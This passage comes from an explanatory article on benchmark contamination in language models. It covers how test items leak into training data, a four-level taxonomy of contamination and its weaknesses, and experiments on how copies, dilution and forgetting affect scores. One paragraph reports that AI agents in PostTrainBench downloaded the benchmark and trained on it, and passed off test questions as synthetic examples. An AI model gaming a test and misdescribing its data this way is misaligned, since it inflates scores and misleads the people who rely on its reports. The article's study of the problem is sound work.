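# Levels of benchmark contamination: how much of a test a language model has seen, how far that distorts its score, and how hard it is to detect

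## How test material reaches a model before the test

Benchmark contamination occurs when a language model is exposed during training to the content of a test, or to information about that test, in a way that distorts the model's score. Language models learn to produce text from very large collections of existing text, much of it taken from the web. Researchers also publish their tests on the web, often with the answers, so test material can easily end up in the training data. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (Xu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem similarly and sorts it into four levels of severity, from related content up to complete questions with their answers.

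### Benchmarks and what their scores estimate

A benchmark is a standardized test for AI models, consisting of a fixed set of questions and a rule for marking the answers. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), poor results on a speech-to-text benchmark in 1987 helped bring on a long slump in AI research, and a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 helped reverse it.

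A benchmark is made up of items, each consisting of a question and its correct answer, called the label. *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) includes a typical multiple-choice item, which asks what some people saw as the flaw in Anderson's ACT theory of cognition and offers four options. The label is B, the option that the theory is untestable. In other benchmarks the label is a number, or a set of small checks that submitted code has to pass. A training text can contain questions, labels, or facts about the benchmark as a whole, such as the source and date of its questions, how often each answer letter is correct, and the guidelines for writing the labels.

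The particular questions in a test matter little, because people use a model's score on that sample to estimate how well it would do on new questions from the same source. Lecture slides from mlfoundations make this point about the 100,000 images in ImageNet's test set. The University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* defines the quantity being estimated as the expected loss on a random future example. If a model would answer a share *p* of all questions from that source correctly, its score on *n* of them has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model with a true success rate of 60% on GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark with 1,319 test questions, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points.

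The formula assumes that the test questions played no part in building the model. The textbook chapter *Generalization*, from Dive into Deep Learning, explains that a model's error on its training data is generally a biased estimate of its error on other data, because the model depends on the data it was trained on. Adding more questions does not remove this bias. Machine learning has traditionally guarded against it by splitting the data into a training set and a test set. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a practice in which model builders may do whatever they like with the training set, and models are ranked on the test set. The split is hard to maintain when the training set is a large part of the public web.

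### Token probability and loss

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the basic form of training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over the text. A loss near zero means the model predicted the text almost perfectly.

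The table below compares a sentence that most models have memorised with one that probably no model has. The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token for simplicity.

| Sentence | Probability of the second, third and fourth word | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Twinkle, twinkle, little star | 0.90, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Plumbers rarely paint lighthouses | 0.01, 0.02, 0.001 | 5.14 |

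Both sentences consist of ordinary words. The first has a low loss because the training text contains it many times over, and enough copies of the second would bring its loss down too. (A low loss does not prove memorisation, since some sentences are easy to predict without any earlier exposure.)

A benchmark score can depend directly on loss. Li and colleagues computed the perplexity of each option in a multiple-choice question, which is the exponential of the average loss, and took the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer. Training on text that contains the question joined to its correct answer is likely to lower that option's loss, so the model may get the mark whether or not it could have worked out the answer.

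### Training stages and routes of exposure

Most companies do not publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute trained its open model. The institute first pretrained the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly general text. A shorter "midtraining" stage used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and the next stage used long documents. The model then went through supervised finetuning, in which it learned to imitate worked answers, followed by preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning.

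The simplest way for test questions to enter pretraining data is through web pages that quote them. A student posts an exam question on a forum, someone replies with the answer, and a crawler collects the page. Li and colleagues looked for six multiple-choice benchmarks in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much pretraining text. They used a search engine to find pages that contained an item nearly word for word, then checked whether the archive's index listed those pages. They found matches for 45.8% of C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, and 29.1% of MMLU, an English benchmark that covers many academic subjects. For Winogrande, whose creators wrote its questions from scratch, the figure was 1.1%. Most of the matching pages included the answer. These percentages measure what a crawler could have collected by late 2023, and a given model may have trained on less of it.

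Counts from the training side look much smaller. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a web corpus for pretraining, reports overlap with nine benchmarks in only 243 of about 62 million documents. The two results are compatible because a benchmark is tiny beside a corpus and one page can contain many test items. In the FLUX corpus, 117 documents contained 322 instances of MMLU questions. The share of documents that contain test material is therefore a poor guide to how much of the test a model has seen.

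**Supervised finetuning.** Later findings make it hard to maintain, as Xu and colleagues did in 2024, that the risk is much lower at this stage because finetuning datasets are relatively small and their builders control them more closely. Ettinger and colleagues found complete validation or test sets in existing datasets that they had planned to use in midtraining. One of these datasets was Flan, an instruction collection whose makers had inserted benchmark data into templates. Contamination also occurred in *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can finetune a small model on their own. Most often, an agent downloaded the benchmark itself and trained on it. Other agents wrote test questions into their data scripts and presented them as synthetic examples.

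Exposure at this stage also trains the model more directly on the answer. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026), the finetuning loss covers only the reasoning steps and the final answer, so every update trains the model to produce them when given the question.

In **reinforcement learning**, the model generates its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. For arithmetic problems, Kocyigit and Yildirim gave two points whenever the final number matched the stored answer. A test item in the training set would therefore influence the model through its stored answer, even though the model never reads that answer. Builders of mathematics datasets for this stage scrape, generate and recombine problems from many earlier collections (Xin, 2026, *What Should We Remove?*), which can bring in copies of test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks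 Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had carried out decontamination, the removal of training texts that match test items, and has since corrected the error.

**Synthetic data.** Much training text now comes from other models, and it can be used at any stage of training. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes an indirect route, in which the model that writes the training problems may itself have trained on the documents behind the test and may reproduce what it memorised. How often this happens is unclear. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) searched model-rewritten web text for runs of ten tokens shared with benchmarks, and found them in at most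 0.057% of the generated documents. This suggests that literal copies are rare in such data, but not how many problems survive in other words. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists synthetic data built from benchmark problems as one source of contamination, and notes that its own scan would miss a paraphrased or translated item.

### Score inflation

Score inflation is the difference between a model's score and the score that the same model would have had without the exposure:

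inflation = score with exposure − score without exposure

Normally only the model's actual score is available, not the score it would have had without seeing the test. On ZebraLogic, for example, an Olmo 3 model scored 18% after supervised finetuning, 28.4% after preference tuning and 32.9% after reinforcement learning on data that included the test puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues think that direct training on the puzzles probably explains the last rise, of 4.5 points. But the score had already risen 10.4 points during preference tuning, and they found no copies of the puzzles in the preference data. Some of the last rise may also be real improvement in reasoning. To separate the two, someone would have to repeat the reinforcement learning without the puzzles.

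Repeating a model's entire training is rarely affordable. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model occupied 1,024 specialised processors for about 56 days, at a cost that Ettinger and colleagues put at $2.75 million. They did, however, run the midtraining stage both with and without the contaminated data. Without the test material, scores fell substantially on some benchmarks, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. The clean run did better on GSM8K, even though that test had leaked completely, and they pass on the explanation that the leaked copies had a different format from the test. The cleaning also removed more than 60,000 of DROP's official training examples, which a model may legitimately learn from, so part of the drop on that test may come from losing those examples.

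Kocyigit and Yildirim deliberately trained contaminated and clean versions of four small open models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. They continued the pretraining of each model on 25 billion tokens, once with five copies of the test sets of GSM8K and MBPP (a benchmark of short programming tasks) near the beginning and once without. The contaminated version's score jumped on exposure, then fell until the gap between the two versions was close to zero. After supervised finetuning or reinforcement learning on clean data, the gap reopened, in most cases to more than two points and at most to about four. The size of the inflation therefore depends on when it is measured, and a model that shows none at the end of pretraining may show it after further training. The error bars do not cover variation between training runs, which matters for gaps this small.

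When researchers have no matching model trained without the test material, they have to rely on comparisons between tests. The quantum field theory project measured how much reinforcement learning raised its model's scores. The gains were 5.6 and 5.9 points on two sets of problems adapted from public sources, and 5.7 points on a private benchmark that could not have leaked. If leaked solutions had driven the improvement, the gains should have been larger on the public sets. The comparison covers only the reinforcement learning stage, so contamination in the original model could still have raised its starting score.

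### Memorising an item and learning a skill

Suppose a test question is how much a baker earns from selling 12 rolls at 3 coins each. A model that has only memorised the item still answers 36 when the price changes to 4 coins, while a model that has learned to multiply gets both versions right. Training a model on multiplication exercises is legitimate. Memorising test items also does not always raise a score. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which models memorised test data but did not always exploit it.

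Cases between these two are harder to classify, such as a training text that contains the baker's problem in other words or the same story with other numbers. Xin had two reviewers sort 594 pairs of training and test problems into categories ranging from the same problem, possibly reworded, through changed numbers, to related and unrelated problems. The reviewers disagreed on 63 pairs. Xin counts a problem with changed numbers and a different answer as legitimate training data. By contrast, Spiesberger and colleagues call a training text a semantic duplicate of a test item if its wording differs but learning to solve it is enough to solve the item. By that standard, the baker's problem with new prices would probably count as a duplicate.

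Their experiments give some reason to care about the wider category. They finetuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and held out the other half. Accuracy on the held-out mysteries rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, although the model had not memorised them, at least not from this training. Accuracy on a related detective benchmark did not clearly change, but those scores were so close to guessing that they are weak evidence about whether the model's reasoning had improved more generally. Partial exposure of this kind is probably more common than outright copying, but it is much less clear whether a model that has seen less of a test gains less from it, or whether the exposure is harder to detect.

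## The four levels and the two claims made about them

In their 2024 survey, Xu and colleagues place contamination on a scale of four levels: semantic, information, data and label. They argue that contamination becomes more severe and easier to detect towards the label level.

### What counts at each level

At the semantic level, the lowest of the four, the training data contain material that derives from the benchmark, shares its topic or comes from the same source. Xu and colleagues expect such material to bias a model on particular subjects. One of their examples is sentiment analysis, in which a model labels texts as positive or negative. A model trained on material about the pandemic may be biased towards labelling texts about COVID-19 as negative.

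At the information level, the training data contain facts about the benchmark, such as its metadata, the period its texts come from, how often each label occurs, or what outside reviewers wrote about it. *DCR* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives the example of ArSen, an Arabic sentiment benchmark in which 70% of the sentences are neutral. A model that had seen this figure in training and recognised the benchmark might answer "neutral" more often.

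At the data level, the training data contain the test questions without their labels. Xu and colleagues think this affects what a model learns about the patterns in the data. At the label level, the training data also contain the labels, so the model can memorise the answers directly.

Suppose a benchmark of school arithmetic includes the baker's problem in this form: "A baker sells 12 rolls at 3 coins each. How many coins does the baker earn?" The label is 36. The table below shows an invented training text for each level, next to an analogy from *DCR* in which the model is a student about to take a final exam.

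| Level | What the student gets before the exam | Training text that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The exam questions in different wording | "Twelve rolls went for 3 coins apiece. What did the bakery take in?" |
| Information | A tip that over 60% of the multiple-choice answers are C, or that the exam concentrates on chapter 3 | "Most answers in this benchmark are whole numbers below 100." |
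| Data | The actual exam questions | "A baker sells 12 rolls at 3 coins each. How many coins does the baker earn?" |
| Label | The actual questions and the correct answers | The same question, followed by "36" |

### The formal conditions

The 2025 paper also gives each level a formal condition. Let *d* be a piece of training text, *b* a piece of the benchmark, and *i* a fact about the benchmark. A benchmark is contaminated at a given level if at least one pair of texts meets that level's condition.

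| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| Semantic | sim_meaning(*d*, *b*) ≥ θ₁ |
| Information | sim_information(*d*, *i*) ≥ θ₂ |
| Data | sim_data(*d*, *b*) ≥ θ₃ |
| Label | sim_data(*d*, *b*) ≥ θ₄, and *d* and *b* have the same label |

Each function measures how similar two texts are, and each θ is a threshold that the investigator sets in advance. The definitions do not specify the functions or the threshold values, so two investigators could apply the same definitions to the same training data and disagree about the level of contamination.

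Because one matching pair is enough, the conditions describe the kind of exposure and not the amount. A corpus with a single complete item from GSM8K meets the label-level condition, and so does a corpus with all 1,319. The paper gives a formula for the amount, the share of the benchmark's information that also occurs in the training data, but describes it as too general to work with.

The conditions also overlap. A complete copy of the baker's item has the same meaning as the original, so it meets the semantic condition as well as the data and label conditions. Presumably it should count at the highest level it reaches.

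Requiring labels to match has some odd effects. If someone on a forum answers the baker's problem with 35, the page counts only at the data level, even though training on it might teach the model a wrong answer and lower its score. If a multiple-choice benchmark stores its labels as letters, a copy that lists the options in a different order may have C as the correct answer instead of B. Its label would then not match the original, although the copy still gives the answer away.

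### The severity claim and the detection claim

The severity claim is that contamination becomes more severe with each step from the semantic level to the label level. The detection claim is that it also becomes easier to detect and prevent. Xu and colleagues describe detection and prevention as relatively straightforward when the training data contain questions with labels, and as inherently harder at the semantic and information levels. The data level presumably lies in between.

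They support the severity claim by arguing that a model can memorise and repeat labels, whereas the lower levels only give it tendencies or familiarity with the material. For the detection claim, they point to programming benchmarks, where a developer can filter out code that matches the test solutions but will find it much harder to exclude tutorials that explain how to solve such problems.

Both arguments are plausible, but the survey tests neither claim. It reviews other researchers' work and has no experiment comparing the four levels. The severity claim is also close to circular, because Xu and colleagues use severity to sort contamination into levels. The claim would be testable if severity meant score inflation. Researchers could then train copies of one model on the same items at different levels of contamination and compare how much each copy's score rises.

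The detection claim also needs a measure, such as the share of exposed items that a method finds at a given false-alarm rate. It would help to separate detection from prevention. If the builder of a multiple-choice benchmark makes every answer letter equally common, a model has no uneven distribution to learn. This prevents one form of information-level contamination even if nobody can detect whether a model has read about how the answer letters are distributed.

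In their survey, Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 13 billion parameters was trained on varied versions of a benchmark's test items, such as paraphrases. It then performed about as well on the benchmark as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The usual searches for matching strings do not catch such versions, which supports the detection claim. But the result fits poorly with the severity claim, because reworded items belong to the lowest level.

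The group's later work is inconsistent on this point. *SSA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on fake news detection, calls semantic-level contamination "equally harmful" compared with direct overlap at the data and label levels. *DCR*, published the same year, keeps the original order and builds it into a risk score that automatically counts heavy label-level contamination as severe.

### Where the definitions strain

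The survey defines the semantic level as exposure to "identical and/or derivative content of the benchmark". Taken literally, "identical" includes word-for-word copies, which already belong to the data or label level. The definition works better if the semantic level covers only content that shares the benchmark's meaning, source or topic but not its wording.

Even on this reading, the semantic level is very wide. In the exam analogy, it means that the student has seen the questions in other words. But to represent this level in training material, *DCR* uses research papers on the same task, Wikipedia articles and, for arithmetic, open textbooks on basic mathematics. Studying a mathematics textbook is ordinary exam preparation, so a single severity rating can hardly be right for both that and seeing reworded exam questions.

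The order of the levels is most doubtful for a reworded item that comes with its answer. Suppose the training data contain the sentence "Twelve rolls went for 3 coins apiece, so the bakery took in 36 coins." This sentence contains everything in the baker's item, including the answer, but the survey's definitions place it at the semantic level, the mildest, because the wording is different. The original question without an answer counts two levels higher. The formal conditions leave the reworded sentence's level open. If the function that compares data samples tolerates paraphrases and the threshold θ₄ is low enough, the sentence belongs at the label level. With a strict function, it stays at the semantic level.

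A benchmark's official training set is another difficult case. *DCR* formally defines exposure to this set as information-level contamination, along with exposure to metadata and label frequencies, but its experiment uses the set as data-level material. Neither level fits well, because the training examples are more than facts about the benchmark but are not the test questions.

The scale also has no clear place for an answer seen without its question. This hardly matters for the baker's problem, because the number 36 is useless without the question. It matters more in translation or summarization, where the answer is a whole text. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), a study of machine translation, treats this as a separate kind of exposure and adds test material to the pretraining data as complete pairs, as source sentences alone, or as target sentences alone. For example, a model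 that has seen the target sentence "Diego Cocca will become the new national team trainer for Mexico" has seen the expected answer, even if it has never seen the German original.

### Exposed part and degree of alteration

Much of this trouble arises because the scale combines the question of which part of an item the training data contain with the question of how far the text differs from the original. The table below separates the two and adds, in brackets, the level that the survey's definitions seem to imply. The bottom row uses the translation example because a bare number would be uninformative.

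| Part in the training data | Word for word | Reworded | Different item, same source or topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | The baker's question followed by "36" (label level) | "Twelve rolls went for 3 coins apiece, so the bakery took in 36 coins." (semantic level) | A solved exercise about a florist from the same textbook (semantic level) |
| Question only | The baker's question (data level) | "Twelve rolls went for 3 coins apiece. What did the bakery take in?" (semantic level) | The florist exercise without its solution (semantic level) |
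| Answer only | The English sentence about Diego Cocca (no clear level) | Another English translation of the same German sentence (no clear level) | An English article about Mexican football (semantic level) |

The label and data levels take up one cell each, while the semantic level takes up at least five. The information level has no cell, because the fact that most answers are below 100 describes the benchmark as a whole rather than any single item.

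The border between the second and third columns is debatable. The baker's problem with a new price would probably belong in the second column by Spiesberger and colleagues' standard and in the third by Xin's.

Some comparisons in the table are easy. With the same wording, a text that includes the answer should usually help a model at least as much as one that leaves it out. With the same part of the item exposed, a verbatim copy should be easier to find than a paraphrase, because the usual searches compare wording. Whether a reworded question with its answer is worse than a verbatim question without one is much harder to say. The paraphrase reveals more of the item, but the verbatim question is closer to what the model will see in the test. Xu and colleagues rank the verbatim question as more severe, but that ranking doesn't follow from their definitions.

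The table also shows a gap in the detection claim. A search of the training data for the wording of the baker's question will find it whether or not "36" follows, so the data level and the label level are equally easy to detect this way. Any difference in how easy they are to detect would have to come from another method, such as looking for signs of memorised answers in the model's behaviour.

### Other ways of classifying exposure

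Before the survey appeared, researchers were already sorting contamination by which part of a test item was exposed. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) distinguished input contamination, where the training data contain only the question, from input-and-label contamination, where they also contain the answer. They searched C4, a large corpus of filtered web pages, for exact matches with test items, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

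The share of test inputs found in training data varied widely, even within one benchmark. In QNLI, a model has to decide whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question. The C4 training dataset contained 53.6% of the sentences but only 1.8% of the questions. Training data may therefore include one part of a test input without the other.

For tasks that require a model to write text, Dodge and colleagues searched the corpus for the expected output. They found 15.49% of the reference summaries from XSum, a news summarization benchmark, and 24.88% of those from TIFU-short, another summarization benchmark. They report these figures under input-and-label contamination, but a match shows only that the summary is in the corpus. The article may not be, so these cases may belong in the bottom row of the table.

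Li and colleagues applied the same distinction to their web search for multiple-choice items. They found 3,399 MMLU questions with their answers and 678 without. For C-Eval, the counts were 547 and 69. In these counts, label-level exposure is far more common than data-level exposure. But their search queries joined each question to its correct answer, which probably made pages without the answer less likely to turn up, so the true share of questions without answers could be higher.

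Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, proposed three categories that correspond roughly to the upper three levels of the survey:

- Guideline contamination means that the model has seen the instructions for the people who labelled the data. These are often public, even when the benchmark itself requires a licence, and detailed ones contain examples.
- Raw text contamination means that the model has seen the texts before anyone added labels to them.
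- Annotation contamination means that the model has seen the labels. Sainz and colleagues consider this the most harmful case if the labels belong to the test set, because it completely invalidates the experiment.

They treat exposure to the official training set as a milder form of annotation contamination. Comparisons with other models that used the same training set remain fair, but nobody can still claim that the model solved the task with no examples or only a few. This seems a better way to classify the training set than either of the two in *DCR*.

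Raw text can also reveal part of an answer. Sainz and colleagues mention MultiCoNER 2, a benchmark built from Wikipedia in which a model has to find the names in a text and say what kind of thing each one refers to. A model that has read Wikipedia with its original link markup already has information about where the names begin and end, so it has seen more than the bare questions but less than the full labels. Because the benchmark comes from the same articles, the case could also count at the semantic level.

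Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, instead classify contamination by how the text has been altered. Exact contamination means that the same text occurs in both the training data and the test. Syntactic contamination means that the training data contain the test text in a different form with the same meaning, such as with different spacing, a synonym or a paraphrase. In their example, the training data and the test both ask for a Python function that checks whether a number is prime, but the test version begins with an extra sentence telling the model that it is a helpful code assistant.

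Neither version of this example contains a solution, and the definitions don't depend on whether one is present, so they distinguish the table's columns but not its rows. Chen and colleagues count altered items as contamination, but acknowledge that this is debated because it is hard to tell whether a model has recalled such an item or worked it out. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) goes further and puts verbatim, reworded and translated items in one class, because it sorts contamination by the remedy it defeats and keeping the test private would have prevented all three.

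*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) comes closest to addressing both questions. It describes a leaked item as the result of one or more operations on the original. Masking removes part of the item, such as the question or the wrong options. Noising changes its form, for instance by rewording it or putting the answer first, and augmenting adds material. These operations can be combined, so a text can be both incomplete and reworded. Two more operations apply to the whole benchmark. In selection, only some of the items leak, and in distribution, unrelated documents separate them. These two capture some of the differences in amount and arrangement that the four levels leave out.

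They also tested an answer-only case by continuing the pretraining of GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, on test summaries without the articles. After finetuning on the ordinary training set, this model did worse on all three summarization benchmarks than one that was only finetuned. So seeing the answers does not always help, at least in a model of this kind.

Palavalli and colleagues disagree with the survey most sharply about questions without answers. They define contamination as a leak that gives a signal about the correct label of at least one test item. This definition generally excludes exposure to the questions alone, which Xu and colleagues rank as the second most severe level, and it also excludes exposure to the guidelines. Yet Palavalli and colleagues expect that pretraining on the questions will probably improve a model's score by making it more familiar with that kind of text.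 If it does, the exposure distorts the result and counts as contamination under the survey's definition, even if it reveals no label.

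## Label level: test questions with their answers

Researchers can study label-level exposure by adding a known number of copies of a test, answers included, to the training data and comparing the model's accuracy on those items with its accuracy on held-out items. The gain in accuracy depends on how often each item appears in the training data, how much other text the model is trained on, and how the benchmark scores answers.

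### From lower loss to a correct answer

Suppose the training data contain the baker's question followed by "36". If the model gives "36" a probability of 0.02 after the question, the loss on that token is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. Training on each copy changes the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make "36" slightly more probable after this question. Once the probability reaches 0.2, the loss is about 1.6.

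At that point the model may still get the question wrong. If it always writes the most probable token, and "15" has a probability of 0.3, it will write "15". The score changes only when "36" becomes more probable than every alternative. Multiple-choice tests often require a lower probability, because the scoring program compares only the listed options. If "15" is not one of them, a probability of 0.2 can be enough for "36" to be chosen.

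Long answers are harder to reproduce because the probabilities of their tokens multiply. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99 and samples tokens according to their probabilities, it has a 37% chance of reproducing a 100-token solution exactly and a 2% chance of reproducing a 400-token one.

### Memorising a label and exploiting it

A model can also memorise a label without benefiting from it in the test. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, showed this with BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in masked words. They pretrained it on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled film reviews from SST-5, a sentiment benchmark, then finetuned it on the benchmark's training examples. Before finetuning, they measured memorisation as how much more accurately the model filled in the labels of test reviews it had seen than of those it had not. After finetuning,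 they measured exploitation, the benefit from having seen the labels, as the difference in test accuracy between the same two groups of reviews.

With 200 copies of the benchmark data in 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorisation reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies in 600 million tokens, memorisation was still 15 points, but exploitation was below 1. BERT needed so many copies partly because it masked each word only 15% of the time, so 100 copies gave it about 15 attempts at predicting a label. Current models predict every token and can learn from the label in every copy. The specific numbers are therefore a poor guide to current models, but newer experiments show the same gap between what a model has stored and what it scores.

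### How many copies it takes

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, on which the model has to write out its own solution. They pretrained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text plus between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test set. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be a good use of a fixed computing budget. They also had the scoring program repaired, because it marked about 30% of the benchmark's own solutions as wrong.

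With up to 10 copies, the models scored about the same as the uncontaminated ones, which solved almost nothing. Near 100 copies, the scores jumped almost to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

The loss on the test solutions fell much earlier. For each number of copies, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of the different models:

loss = *E* + *C*₀ · *C*^(−α)

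Here *C* is the computation spent on pretraining, *C*₀ and α are fitted constants, and *E* is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches as *C* grows without limit. *E* fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316 copies, which corresponds to a rise in the typical probability of a correct token from about 3% to 97%.

A single copy of the test brought almost all the models below a loss of 3.594. Taken literally, this means no amount of training on the clean web text could lower the loss as far as one copy did. But each curve is based on at most five small models, with one training run for each combination of model size and number of copies, which is weak evidence of what unlimited computation would achieve. The result also applies only to the loss, and models that had seen one copy still solved almost none of the problems.

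One copy of the test has about 1.4 million tokens, so in this experiment 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data and about 20% of the smallest model's. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, 100 copies would make up less than 0.001%. The threshold of 100 copies is therefore unlikely to hold for large models.

Far fewer copies are enough when the model only has to choose between given answers. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into pretraining data, repeating some 4 times and others up to 144 times, and held out 10,000 others. The table below gives their results for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

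| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy on held-out items | On items seen 4 times | On items seen 12 times | On items seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

The model with 350 million parameters gained 11 points from four copies. Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model had almost the same size and amount of training data, but 10 copies of MATH barely changed its score. The scoring method probably explains much of this difference. Bordt and colleagues counted the option with the highest likelihood as the model's answer, so a small shift in probability could turn a wrong answer into a right one. In MATH, the model had to write a whole solution to a problem far beyond its ability.

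In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found that even a single copy raised scores on three benchmarks, in models trained on 100 billion tokens. In preliminary experiments with a single copy, Bordt and colleagues often saw differences of one or two points, which were within their margin of error.

### Dilution

Training on more text weakens the effect of a fixed number of copies of a test question. Bordt and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on increasing amounts of text. At twice the standard 20 tokens per parameter, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 points. At fifteen times the standard amount, they could no longer measure any gain.

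Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted test items, book passages and invented biographies into these corpora, and chose at random which texts to include and how many times (1, 4, 16, 64 or 256). For the same number of copies, the models trained on the larger corpus memorised less on nearly every task. The 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies to memorise a text than the smaller ones.

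*The Contamination Paradox*, a workshop paper by several members of Schaeffer's group, offers an explanation for both results. It treats the benchmark's share of the training tokens as a dose. A model with more parameters has more capacity to memorise the test, and at a larger dose, memorising it reduces the total training loss more. The same leaked test can therefore have a large effect in a small experiment and very little effect in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

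Schaeffer and colleagues also extended training with fresh web text, up to sixteen times the standard amount. The extra text lowered the loss on MATH in models with little contamination. In heavily contaminated models it raised the loss, because the copies made up a smaller share of the training data. The effect reversed at 32 copies for the smallest model, but at a single copy for a model with 93 million parameters.

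### Forgetting

The order of the training data also matters. Bordt and colleagues showed a small model all the copies of the test items in one early stretch of training. After further training on five times the standard amount of text, the model scored no higher on items it had seen as many as 144 times than on held-out items. When they instead continued training on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, the model kept some of its advantage on the items it had seen, which suggests that forgetting depends on training with new text.

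They then tried this on OLMo-7B, an older 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute. Four copies of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After they continued pretraining for 13% of the time left in the original run, 87% of the gain disappeared. A gain of about 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks, and the other two showed no measurable gain.

One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The direct contribution of an early update shrinks along with the parameters. After *T* more steps, the fraction that remains is

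(1 − γ₁λ)(1 − γ₂λ) … (1 − γ_*T*λ)

where γ is the learning rate, which sets how large each update is, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps. In Bordt and colleagues' small model, forgetting was faster than this formula predicts. They applied the formula to two large models and concluded that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They did not have the computing budget to test this directly. An early update also affects all the later ones, so its influence can outlast its direct contribution.

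In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues inserted their texts into different quarters of the training run. A model that saw the texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while one that saw them only in the last quarter had memorised more than one that saw them throughout. Magar and Schwartz had found the opposite for exploitation, which reached 17 points after early exposure and vanished after late exposure. Their learning rate fell steadily during training, so late examples changed the model less. When they kept the rate constant, late examples had more effect. The *Hubble* result is a better guide to current models because it comes from much larger models and corpora.

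A model may still retain something from a test even when its score shows no sign of it. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, finetuning restored a score gain that had disappeared. Bordt and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test whether finetuning would restore a lost gain in their models.

### Finetuning, temperature and solution length

Schaeffer and colleagues found that finetuning can also have the reverse effect. Finetuning on MATH's official training problems lowered the test loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test, but raised it for those that had seen more than 10. On altered problems that none of the models had seen, finetuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases. The models were therefore learning something general from the training problems, but those that had seen more than 10 copies were also forgetting memorised solutions, which raised their test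 loss more than the general learning lowered it.

The two experiments may disagree because Kocyigit and Yildirim started with larger, already capable models, exposed them to only five copies, and measured scores instead of loss. A worse result after finetuning can therefore be a sign of heavy contamination, but an improvement does not rule contamination out.

The effect of contamination on a score also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The MATH scores were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56. At 1, the scores of models that had seen 1,000 copies fell by a factor of up to 40, to about the level of uncontaminated models. The scores of models that had seen 10 copies or fewer only halved, but they were already close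 to zero.

Longer solutions give the model more chances to stray from the memorised text. In the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and eliminated nearly all correct answers on solutions of 400 tokens.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe this mathematically. In most of their models, the loss on the token at position *t* of a solution is roughly *B* + *A* · *t*^(−β), where *A*, *B* and β depend on the model and the number of copies. The loss falls along the solution because each correct token makes it clearer which memorised text is coming. The chance of reproducing all *T* tokens is then approximately

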